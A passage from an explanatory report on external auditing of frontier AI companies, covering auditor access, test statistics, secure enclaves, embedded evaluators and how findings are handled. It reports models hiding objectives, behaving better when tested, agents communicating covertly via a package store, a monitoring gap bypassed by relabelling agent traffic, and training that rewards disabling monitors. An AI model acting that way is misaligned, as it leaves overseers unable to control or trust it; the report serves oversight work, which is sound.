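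An auditor could have made up for the missing layer with more transcripts for Mistral, but even 30 times as many fell far short for Qwen. An access rule that works for one model may therefore require too little or too much access to another.

More queries help only when the evidence is already in what the auditor can see but is noisy, as with the fairness gap. In the manipulation task, a bare "yes" looked the same whether it came from the right input or the wrong one, so 1,400 such answers per model were no more useful than one. Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and developers could negotiate on this basis. A developer that won't reveal a model's internals could offer a fairness auditor more queries instead, but this wouldn't help an auditor who suspects the developer of swapping the answers.

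The experiment doesn't show how much access an auditor of GPT-6.2 Astra would need. The classifiers in the first two tasks had only five inputs, and even the largest language model tested is far behind frontier models. Goyal and colleagues could also train the probes only because they knew the right answers. A real auditor doesn't have thousands of a model's replies already labelled as lies or honest answers.

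The probe results show the minimum auditors could achieve, since another method might do better with the same resources. In the lie task, logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method, did about as well as the best probes almost everywhere, which may be why larger probes added so little. The experiment's measure of compute also excludes the compute needed to run the target model or to have another model read transcripts, as METR's investigators did at OpenAI.

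The probes might also have missed a more determined attempt to cheat. In the manipulation task, the hidden layers were genuine but came from the wrong input. A developer might instead invent internals to match the false answer. Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder than changing the answer alone, but they did not test it.

### The auditing game

The experiment also left out the target's weights, its training data and the company's records. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, provides some evidence on the first two. It describes a game in which players had to discover an objective hidden in a language model. According to Goyal and colleagues' summary, players with the weights and training data found the objective, while those limited to an API did not.

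The game is closer to a real audit than the probe experiment, because players had to work out what was wrong without thousands of labelled examples. But it was one game about one model, and a different group might have succeeded through the API. The successful players had both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show which they needed. This matters to a developer that would let auditors search its training data on site but would never give them access to the weights.

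### How many tests are enough

Auditors will still run many tests and count the failures, whatever level of access they have. Suppose a model passes all 300 of a set of independent tests. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, and if the rate were higher, the chance would be smaller. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

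If no test fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. To get the limit below 0.1%, the auditor needs about 3,000 tests without a failure, and to get it below one in a million, about 3 million. If each test takes an agent an hour, 3,000 tests take 125 days one after another, or one day with 125 running at once. A single failure among 300 tests raises the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

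Whether a 1% failure rate is good enough depends on the kind of failure and on how many people use the model. At a million requests a day, a rate just under 1% allows almost 10,000 daily failures. That may be tolerable for clumsy translations but not for working instructions for a weapon.

Cen and colleagues suggest that capping the number of queries might be appropriate, because someone with unlimited queries could in theory reconstruct the model. But a low cap would prevent auditors from measuring rare failures, so the developer and auditor should first agree on the failure rate that worries them and then calculate the cap from that rate.

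The calculation also requires the tests to be independent. An auditor who runs 30 scenarios ten times each has 300 results, but the model may behave the same way every time it sees a given scenario. In the worst case, the 300 results provide only as much information as 30 tests, and the upper limit is nearly 10%.

Tests that don't resemble real use cause a more serious problem. Suppose 10% of real requests are long coding sessions, in which the model fails 30% of the time, and it never fails at anything else. Its overall failure rate is 3%. An auditor who tests it with 300 short questions sees no failures and concludes that the rate is below 1%. With 30,000 short questions, the auditor would be even more confident in the wrong answer, concluding that the rate is below 0.01%. The same thing can happen if the model recognises the tests and behaves better in them.

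Attackers are even harder to allow for, because they look for the rare input that works and then use it repeatedly. The failure rate on ordinary requests is a poor guide to how long that search would take. Casper and colleagues note that auditors can't guarantee anything about a black-box system from a finite number of queries without further assumptions. They hope that auditors will eventually understand a model's internal calculations well enough to rule out whole classes of failure, but researchers have so far managed thorough analyses only for simple tasks in small networks.

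Logs are a more immediate way to improve audits of ordinary use. An auditor who can sample real requests will include uses such as long coding sessions in the right proportion without having to think of them. A new model has no such logs, so the auditor could start with its predecessor's and add tests for whatever people are likely to try with a more capable model.

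## Working inside a company and protecting its secrets

An auditor who samples real requests may read customers' private conversations, and one who examines the weights could copy a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to build. Even an ordinary API carries some risk. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used one to extract training data or to train another model to imitate the original. Attackers might also break into the auditor's computers. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, list model theft and tampering among the dangers of remote testing, and nation-states among the possible attackers.

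Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret. When they send a test through an API, the developer's computers receive the questions in readable form. The questions can then end up in later training data, even by accident, and spoil the test. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites researchers who found strong evidence of such leaks in roughly half of the 31 models they examined. A developer can promise not to store the questions or train on them, but the auditor has no easy way to check.

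### Laptops, rooms and small teams

The simplest precaution is for the developer to lend the auditor a laptop that opens only agreed files, blocks copying and records what the auditor does. This works well for policies, test reports and samples of logs. But the recording also shows the developer which files the auditor opened and which questions the auditor typed, so an auditor who suspects that someone has hidden a test result would reveal that suspicion. To prevent this, the two sides could have a security firm keep the recordings and open them only if something leaks.

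For more sensitive material, the auditor can work in a room at the developer's offices, on computers with no outside connection. This protects the weights well because they are large. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter. Even if data could leave the room at one megabyte per second, copying the model would take more than 11 days. A training method is much harder to protect because an auditor can remember the main idea after leaving.

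In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell called on-site evaluation the preferred format but said it was "currently unfeasible". By November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four outside organisations, included a secure on-site environment in its terms.

The developer can also limit how many auditors see its most valuable secrets. Companies do this before a merger, when the buyer needs to know the other firm's prices and customers but the deal might still fall through. A small team, often of outside lawyers and accountants, reads the sensitive files and gives the buyer's managers only its conclusions. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI audits, where part of the audit team would see certain information on site under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement. For example, two auditors out of eight might read the full training recipe and tell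 the others only whether the training rewards the model for hiding mistakes. The two should read the recipe separately before discussing it, because the other six can't check their conclusion.

When information is too sensitive even for that, Brundage and colleagues propose having an AI system summarise or analyse it. But METR's investigators at OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes when it read transcripts for them. Using the developer's own model to summarise the evidence against the developer also creates a conflict of interest. A cleared auditor would at least need to compare a random sample of the summaries with the originals.

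### Letting the developer run the auditor's code

An auditor can study a model's internals without receiving a copy of the weights. The auditor writes a program, the developer runs it on the model, and the auditor gets the results. If the auditor can run any process this way, Tlaie and Farrell call the access "de facto white-box". For instance, to find out whether a model represents a user's politics, the auditor could send code that trains a classifier on the model's activations and returns only the classifier's accuracy.

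The weights never leave the developer's computers, but the developer can read the auditor's code and test questions. The auditor also has to trust that the developer ran the code on the right model and returned the real results. A dishonest developer could swap either one, much as in the manipulation task that Goyal and colleagues gave their artificial auditors. The method is most useful when the auditor trusts the developer and the experiment still works if the developer sees the tests in advance.

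### Hiding the model and the test from each other

A secure enclave is meant to solve both problems. It is a protected part of a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory, so even the data centre's owner can't read it. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running. The auditor and the developer each compare this fingerprint with the one they expect. If it matches, the developer sends in the model and the auditor sends in the questions. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

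Both sides must first approve the code, since it could contain an instruction to send the questions to the developer. This is difficult if the code is secret, so Trask, Messing and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code, provided that software confirms that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out. Both sides also have to trust that the chip manufacturer and the cloud company won't work together against them.

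OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried an early version in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AISI. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how they used an enclave on an NVIDIA H100, a chip widely used for AI. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows from a public biology dataset replaced AISI's secret tests. Each side also provided a fake version of its material so that a researcher could write the test without seeing the real version.

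Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everybody on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent most of the remaining time reviewing and approving things. An auditor who wanted to run 20 different programs, each with its own approval, would need about nine hours on calls like this. That is manageable for a fixed set of questions but slow for an investigation in which each question depends on the previous answer.

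The pilot showed that two organisations could agree on a computation and carry it out this way. It did not protect any real secrets, and the outside researcher could see the model's full design.

### The first trial with real secrets

Google DeepMind announced a more realistic trial on 27 August 2026, using Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model whose weights Google keeps secret. AVERI tested the model on questions from MLCommons, an industry group that makes benchmarks. The questions dealt with weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers, and no model had processed them before. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare a model that has already seen its test questions to a student who sees the exam questions in advance. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private questions about harmful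 content in Singapore.

According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the model's responses. But the evaluators had to trust Google more than the design was meant to require. Some of the code that ran the model was proprietary, and Google considered it too much work to replace, so AVERI could not have all the code inspected or checked against the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Google also owned the cloud and ran the service that verified the chip's signature. An auditor who suspected Google of cheating would want another company to do both.

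The security firm CENSUS separately examined the same kind of machine, an H100 enclave on Google's cloud. CENSUS's *Challenging the boundaries of confidential computing for AI* confirms that the basic protections work as intended but also identifies security weaknesses to fix. Another limitation is that the signed fingerprint covers the software but not the weights, so the auditor needs a separate check that the developer has loaded the model that customers use.

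Model size is a harder problem. The trial used a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, while a trillion-parameter model needs at least 13 such chips just to hold its weights at one byte per parameter. The enclave would have to cover all of them and the connections between them. OpenMined and its partners pointed out after the 2024 pilot that the timing of messages between chips could reveal something about the model. Trask and colleagues put the slowdown from the enclave at less than 5%. They consider legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck, and hope that checking an enclave will one day be as easy as looking for the padlock in a web browser. NIST is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and intends to use the results to inform voluntary standards.

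When a model fails a secret test, the auditor has to reveal enough for the developer to fix the problem. SecureBio's early report, for example, helped OpenAI change GPT-6.2 Astra before release. An auditor with 1,000 private questions could show the developer 100 of them, including some that the model failed, and leave those out of later scores. The other 900 would stay secret for the retest. If the model then did much better on the 100 than on the 900, the developer had probably fixed the examples and not the underlying problem.

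### Evaluators who stay for months

An embedded evaluator works for an outside organisation but spends weeks or months inside the developer, with access similar to its staff's. Some early stays were short. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a red-teamer had spent three weeks inside Anthropic by May 2026. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, so even a short stay can be useful.

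By then, several company leaders had endorsed the idea. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, links to posts by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. The signatories want every frontier company to embed several organisations and give the evaluators full editorial control. They also oppose embedding organisations that do other significant business with the developer. This condition may be difficult for a large consulting firm such as Accenture to meet. Anthropic announced a partnership with Accenture on embedded evaluation in September 2026.

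OpenAI's pilot began with agreements on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. OpenAI's terms cover how the two sides set the scope, resolve disputes, talk to employees and publish results. Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests from post-training, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce wants to know how well those tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

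Apollo Research has a broader task. It is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the mechanisms meant to keep them, or their successors, under control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions, which follow a model through development:

- Does training give the model an incentive to subvert control?
- Can tests bring this behaviour out?
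- Does it happen when staff use the model internally?
- Would anyone be able to detect the reasoning behind it?

Suppose a training task gives a model a higher score when the model switches off a program that records its actions. The team could notice this in the scoring code, test whether later checkpoints switch off other monitors, and search the logs of internal use for real cases. An auditor who had only the final model could only test whether it switches off other monitors, and would have no earlier checkpoints to compare it with.

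The pilot probably does not give evaluators anything like staff access. On 12 September, Altman promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but thinks OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Apollo argued in September that meaningful outside testing requires "employee-equivalent access", but it now works under "scoped rules of access".

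### What embedding gains

The main advantage of embedding evaluators is early warning. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing final checkpoints could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. This is right, but embedded evaluators might have missed it too. OpenAI's agents were already using the company's package store to communicate in May, and OpenAI's staff missed several warning signs despite having all the access they needed. An outsider would have needed to be looking at the right logs to catch the problem.

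Embedded evaluators also learn how the company works. The investigators at OpenAI misunderstood the word "PHASEONE" until their third visit, whereas someone who had worked there for two months might have asked a colleague what it meant. An embedded evaluator could also have requested the missing transcripts right away instead of waiting for another visit. Getting information quickly is especially valuable during post-training, when a model can change every few days.

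### What can go wrong

Evaluators who have lunch for four months with the people whose work they are judging may start to share those people's assumptions, which is the groupthink that outsiders are supposed to prevent. Apollo had already worked with OpenAI on stress-testing OpenAI's training against scheming, so it knows the subject well but may now have to judge methods it helped to improve.

Evaluators may also go easy on a company because they hope to return or to work there. Bak-Coleman argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that the AI Evaluator Forum's independence rules cannot deal with how the prospect of future access influences evaluators. An earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), compares embedded evaluators to the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. But those inspectors work for a regulator and the plant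 can't remove them, whereas OpenAI invited Apollo and the others. One draft bill in the US Congress would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

Embedding also gives a few people a great deal of access. A thief could bribe or hack any of them, and hardly anyone outside can check their conclusions. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators who see a lot and many outside auditors who see less but are more independent. The public may also learn little from either group. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Apollo's agreement at least lets it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

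### Rotation and a second team

Replacing evaluators regularly helps keep them from becoming too close to the company, but each replacement has to learn the work from the beginning and is one more person who knows the secrets. If a company replaced a whole team of six every four months, 18 people would have had access within a year, and each new team would start with no experience of the company. If it replaced only two people each time, 10 people would have had access, and four experienced members would always remain. The company should not control the replacements, because it could use them to remove its harshest critics.

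Rotation doesn't help if the whole organisation wants to be invited back. A fixed-term contract that the company can't end over a finding it dislikes would remove some of that pressure. Embedding several organisations, as the AI Evaluator Forum's signatories recommend, makes it more likely that someone will object, provided they may publish their disagreements. Brundage and colleagues also propose cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers.

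The best protection is probably a separate team that has never worked inside the company. It could run its own private tests without telling the embedded evaluators what they contain, then compare the two teams' results. An enclave suits the separate team because that team needs only a fixed set of questions and no help from the developer's staff.

| Arrangement | What it protects | What is lost | Where it fits best |
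| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitored laptop | Documents and logs | Privacy of the auditor's questions | Planning; yearly reviews of the company |
| On-site room | Weights and data | Time; the auditor's usual tools | Data checks; post-training |
| Small cleared team | Training methods and other key secrets | Checks by the rest of the audit team | Before and during the first training run |
| Developer runs the auditor's code | Weights | Secrecy of the tests; proof that the results are real | Checkpoints during training |
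| Secure enclave | Weights and private tests | Freedom to explore; for now, the largest models | Release candidates; updates after release |
| Embedded evaluators | Weights and data, which stay on site | Some independence; secrecy of methods from the evaluators | Post-training and internal use |

In the earlier example of a model that takes 24 weeks from the start of training to release, a four-month stay could begin in week 7 and last until release. The embedded team could read the practice tasks before post-training starts in week 12 and look for password guessing in the first logs of internal use in week 16. The separate team could then test the release candidate in week 22. If it found something that the embedded team had missed for 15 weeks, that would show a problem with the embedded team's auditing as well as with the model.

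## From an audit finding to a decision

When auditors find a fault, the developer still has to decide what to do about it. The fault may be expensive to fix, and the people who would fix it are often busy preparing a launch.

### From the first draft to the retest

During a three-week visit to Anthropic in March 2026, METR found a gap in the company's monitoring of its internal AI agents. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that one part of the monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Changing a single setting gave an agent's traffic a different label, so that part of the monitoring missed it.

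If an auditor finds a gap like this during a full audit, the auditor first sends the company a draft so that it can correct factual errors. Staff might point out that agents on one team can't change the setting. Brundage and colleagues would also let the company add evidence and respond to preliminary conclusions, but only at set points, so that it can't wear the auditor down. The final record would include the company's objections and the auditor's answers.

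The company may accept the facts but dispute how serious they are, perhaps because no agent has ever touched the setting. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes sending technical disputes to a panel of evaluators who took no part in the audit. Anything the panel couldn't resolve would stay visible in the record. A company planning to launch next week won't want to wait for a panel, so the audit contract needs to specify whose view applies in the meantime.

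The finding then goes to the team that runs the monitoring. Kalkar and colleagues want the auditor to describe both the problem and the evidence that would show the company has fixed it. In this case, the auditor might ask for 500 independent test sessions with changed labels and require the monitoring to catch all of them. Passing would put the upper limit on the miss rate at about 0.6%. If the two sides agree on this test before the repair starts, the company can't later call a partial repair good enough.

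Charnock and colleagues want the company to make a senior employee formally accountable for its response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. If the repair takes three weeks, someone at that level must decide whether the agents may keep working in the meantime. The White House accord also calls for an independent board committee to oversee findings and responses. Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that sells such assessments, warns in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that these safeguards depend on assessors who can report concerns without pressure to soften them.

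After the repair, the auditor tests again and checks whether the repair has caused new problems. For example, monitoring that now covers all traffic might raise so many alerts that staff stop reading them. The auditor then publishes its report. Charnock and colleagues want the company to respond publicly, explaining which recommendations it will adopt and how, and to follow up with regular progress reports.

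No published audit appears to have included all these steps, but some have included several. SecureBio's finding about GPT-6.2 Astra led to a new version within a week, and SecureBio tested that version before release. For gpt-oss, OpenAI adopted some of its assessors' recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting some of the others, so outsiders can at least judge those reasons.

Claude Opus 4 is harder to classify. Anthropic didn't exactly override Apollo Research's advice, because it never released the snapshot Apollo tested, but Anthropic itself judged whether its fix was good enough.

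### How often companies respond

Stephen Casper and three co-authors looked for public evidence of such responses across the whole field. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which appeared on 18 November 2026, covers reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. Casper and his co-authors narrowed down the findings in several steps:

| What they counted | Number |
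| --- | --- |
| Evaluation reports, March 2023 to August 2026 | 449 |
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that may pose a credible safety hazard, judged by developers' own safety frameworks | 211 |
| Findings that met their criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant findings without a specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 |

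Companies had publicly documented an adequate response to only 25 of the 179 significant findings (14%). Governments and other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some way, but only one case involved binding action.

A finding counts as having a response only if the company publicly documented a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly credited the finding. If a company fixes a fault quietly, or announces the fix without saying who found the fault, that doesn't count. Under this strict definition, even SecureBio's success would count as a failure if only SecureBio had reported it. Non-disclosure agreements probably hide some other successes.

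The sample also differs from audits because many evaluators study public models without any agreement with the developer, which then has no duty to answer them. A company that has hired an auditor and promised a written response might respond better. The newest reports were only about three months old when the analysis appeared. Deciding whether a response is "proportionate" also takes judgement.

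The analysis therefore shows that the public usually can't tell whether companies acted on serious findings, not that companies ignored 86% of them. Casper and his co-authors recommend formal procedures for response, repair, verification and follow-up, based on those in industries such as food, drugs and transport. Even if companies only had to answer each serious finding in public, a later study could separate the faults they fixed from those they ignored.

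### Advice, required reports and vetoes

How seriously a company has to take a finding depends on what the auditor can do if the company ignores it. At present, outside assessors mostly advise. In the process the Frontier Model Forum describes, developers themselves judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or deployment. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) similarly describes outside evaluations as a source of "additional evidence" for claims about abilities and safeguards.

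An advisory audit is easy to arrange, and a company may show more to an auditor that can't stop its launch. The auditor can also try new methods and report tentative suspicions, because a false alarm does little damage. But the company can ignore the advice. The forum post *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* objects more fundamentally that such testing reverses the burden of proof, because development continues unless an outsider shows that a particular system is dangerous, even though evaluators admit they can't show that a system is safe.

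A company could instead require that, before it releases a model, the auditor deliver a report and a named executive answer each serious finding in writing. The company would still decide whether to release the model. If something went wrong, a court or regulator could see what the executive had known.

A company could answer every finding with "we accept the risk" and release anyway. It could also keep awkward subjects out of the audit. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* mentions a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

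Letting the auditor veto the release makes most sense when the harm would be severe and hard to reverse, as when a developer publishes a model's weights, and when the people deciding could lose a lot of money from a delay. A veto would also put the burden of proof on the developer, as proposed in the forum post.

The main argument against a veto is that auditors don't yet know enough to use it well. Cotra (2026), one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standard claims about risk that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute. If an auditor wrongly vetoed one safe model in 20, a developer that releases 12 safe models a year would have a 46% chance of at least one mistaken veto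 (1 − 0.95^12), and would have good reason to fight the auditor over every request for access.

A veto could also discourage auditors. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors, who have much less money than developers, will turn down the riskiest systems for fear of lawsuits. An auditor whose veto had cost a developer billions in sales would be an obvious target for one. A veto that covered only release also wouldn't apply to internal use. OpenAI never meant to sell the research model behind most of the agents in the Hugging Face breach, so such a veto would not have stopped its use.

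Kalkar and colleagues describe audit findings as "evidence, not verdicts" and leave regulators, courts, insurers and buyers to decide what to do about them. Medicine already works somewhat like this in the United States. Drug companies pay fees that fund the review of their trials, but the Food and Drug Administration decides whether a drug is safe enough to sell.

Until AI has a comparable authority, a required report is the best of the three arrangements, provided that a serious finding also delays the release until the board has answered it. A delay of a week or two does far less harm than a mistaken veto, and it gives the auditor time to test a fix. The same rule should apply before a model is used internally.

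### When the company refuses access

An auditor can't report faults in material it hasn't seen. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the auditor record each request for more information, the reason for it, and how a refusal would affect the assessment. The company could offer an alternative, such as a sample of logs instead of all of them. If the two sides still disagreed, an independent arbitrator would decide.

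Missing information isn't always a sign of bad faith. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside firm, FAST Enterprises, for data about its algorithm. When state auditors asked for the data, the agency failed to provide it completely and on time, which hindered later audits. A company that uses somebody else's AI model could easily end up in the same position.

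Financial auditors have standard ways to report such gaps. They give one of four opinions on a company's accounts:

| Opinion | When a financial auditor gives it | Invented example from an AI audit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unqualified | The accounts are fair in all important respects | The monitoring of internal agents works as the company claims |
| Qualified | The accounts are fair except for one important matter, which is wrong or which the auditor couldn't check | The monitoring works, but the company wouldn't let the auditor examine one team's agents |
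| Adverse | Errors are so serious and widespread that the accounts as a whole are misleading | The monitoring misses most of what the agents do |
| Disclaimer | The auditor couldn't check enough to form any opinion | The company withheld the logs, so the auditor can't tell whether the monitoring works |

METR's investigators at OpenAI might have given a qualified opinion, since they couldn't run the research model.

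Brundage and colleagues go further and want auditors to "make adverse inferences" when a company refuses access without adequate justification. They cite the international and American standards for financial audits, but under those standards a refusal normally leads to a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, and an adverse opinion requires evidence that the accounts are wrong. An AI auditor could more easily defend saying that the company withheld the logs without a good reason and that nobody should rely on its claim, because this doesn't require guessing what the logs contain.

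Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to be a valid audit result, so that companies can't pass by withholding information. This only works if the people who read the report treat that result differently from a pass. At a release gate, "insufficient evidence" on an important safeguard should have the same effect as a serious finding. Otherwise a company that expects a serious finding would do better to refuse the auditors access.

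### Who controls what the public reads

The current rules on publication favour findings about finished products. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), GPT-5's evaluators could publish without OpenAI's approval once the model was released, provided they had run their tests independently on the deployed model. Ordinary customers can also test the deployed model, but they can't see how earlier versions behaved, what the company knew, or how the model acts without its filters.

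Some of this has to stay secret. A public report shouldn't explain how to get around DNA screening, for instance, but it can say that a model agreed to help someone do so. Charnock and colleagues would give the company a narrow right to remove sensitive information and leave the evaluator in control of the rest. The evaluator would also say whether the removed material matters to its conclusions. Anthropic's right to redact METR's review of its progress was much broader.

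Brundage and colleagues propose different versions of the audit report for different readers. The board, the relevant executives and in some cases regulators would get the full report. The company could publish a summary, with a statement from the auditor that it is fair, and an arbitrator would settle disputes over what to remove. Having to vouch for the public wording might have prevented the understatement in Anthropic's August risk report, because the auditor could have asked for a change before publication instead of criticising the report months later.

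Kalkar and colleagues would also give businesses that build on a model the findings relevant to their own use, but not the developer's trade secrets. A hospital might learn, for example, that a model often misreads drug doses in long records. Every evaluation would produce a public statement of what the evaluator examined, the overall result and its limits.

### When a conclusion expires

An audit report describes a particular system at a particular time, so before anyone relies on it, the auditor has to check that customers are getting that system. One way is to compare cryptographic hashes of the audited and deployed models' weights. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if even one weight does. The comparison depends on the developer calculating the hash from the file it really uses. The hash also changes when a developer compresses the weights to make the model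 cheaper to run, even though this may hardly affect the model's behaviour.

The auditor should therefore also send a fixed set of questions through ordinary customer accounts and compare the answers with those from the audit. To check more than the weights, the auditor also needs a dated list of the standing instructions, tools and filters, and access to the record of changes.

Brundage and colleagues propose a "live certification" that depends on stated assumptions, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. If an assumption fails, the certificate gets a warning or drops to a lower grade until the auditor has reviewed the change. The company would announce changes in advance. Similarly, in aviation, an organisation that changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements has to apply for an amended certificate.

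Some changes to a system, such as switching off a filter, should reopen an audit. The first version of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested depended on its classifiers to block requests for help with evading DNA screening. Suppose an auditor had certified that system with the classifiers on, and OpenAI had then turned them off for trusted users. The certificate should have lapsed for those users the same day, although the model itself hadn't changed. New tools can matter just as much, for example when a developer first lets a coding assistant send emails or use the internet.

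Adding a line to the standing instructions that tells the model to use British spelling should not reopen an audit. The company could run the agreed questions again, confirm that the answers differ only in spelling, and record the change. Other changes to the instructions can be riskier, because a model may follow harmful instructions too readily, as the early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 did.

Most changes lie between these examples, and there is no agreed threshold. Kalkar and colleagues want a new review whenever the developer deploys an updated version. They put the average time between a leading developer's releases at about two months, which would mean roughly six reviews a year. Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against overreacting to changes.

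Whatever the threshold, the auditor should measure changes from the version it examined. Suppose a contract reopens the audit when a model's score on a hacking test rises by five points, and the developer releases four updates that each add three. The second update should reopen the audit, because the score is then six points above the audited version's. But if the auditor compares each update only with the one before, the audit stays closed even after the score has risen by 12 points.

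A certificate also needs an expiry date, because the tests behind it can become outdated even if the system never changes. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to revise or retire methods when new evidence shows that those methods miss certain behaviours. If researchers discover that models can recognise a widely used deception test, every certificate that relies on that test needs to be reviewed.

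## Who audits, who pays and who checks the auditors

The six companies that signed the White House accord have until 31 December 2026 to hire an external auditor. As of early December, none appears to have publicly named one for this purpose. The companies and the government's AI task force agreed on the deadline on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

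Some of the companies already work with outsiders who might fill the role. OpenAI has four embedded assessors, and Anthropic has a partnership with Accenture. Desai describes the accord as accepting either auditors or evaluators, so a company could perhaps meet the deadline by renaming an existing contract.

Desai's main criticism is that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, such as three weeks of tests through an API or six months of reading logs. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from the minimum qualifications that Desai recommends. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another working auditor asks for rules partly so that careless firms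 can't undercut careful ones. Both auditors have a commercial interest in such rules, but customers and regulators need them too.

The companies have to hire their auditors by the end of December but have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place, so an auditor that starts early might help write those standards and later have to judge its own advice. It would be safer to limit the auditor's work in January to planning, interviews and a list of the records it will need.

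### What each kind of auditor can judge

Suppose a developer claims that it monitors all its internal AI agents and stops any that behave dangerously. Different auditors would check different parts of this claim:

| Auditor | What it could check | What it would probably miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specialist evaluator, such as METR or Apollo Research | Whether an agent can evade the monitoring | Whether staff followed the procedure all year |
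| Accounting or certification firm | Whether staff reviewed each alert on time and recorded what they decided | Dangerous behaviour that never sets off an alert |
| Security tester | Whether an intruder could switch off the monitoring or change its logs | Whether the agents have any tendency to do so |
| Government institute | Whether the monitoring catches attack methods that only people with secret intelligence know about | How managers weigh an alert against a deadline |

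Specialist evaluators know the most about how models behave, but there are few of them. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that non-profits and government institutes together had a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluation. They put METR at 21 to 50 people and Apollo Research at 15 to 20. If Apollo hasn't grown much since, the six people it is sending to OpenAI for four months are 30% to 40% of its staff. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that few people have both the technical and the governance knowledge for this work, and that the companies they would audit often lure them away with lucrative offers.

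Accounting and certification firms are much larger and have long experience of checking whether companies follow their own procedures. Some leading developers already buy SOC 2 examinations, which are standard reviews of how a company protects its customers' data. The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, recently joined with the insurer AIUC to offer a SOC 2 examination together with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. This should help businesses choose an agent, but it is less suited to judging how a developer trained the underlying model. According to Desai, technical evaluators and assurance professionals are both necessary, and neither background qualifies someone to assess every aspect of an AI system.

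Security testers try to break in, as a real attacker would. A successful break-in proves there is a weakness, but a failed attempt is harder to interpret, because a small team with two weeks can't imitate a hostile state with years. Brundage and colleagues also consider tests of AI-specific dangers, such as theft of model weights or poisoned training data, far less developed than ordinary security testing.

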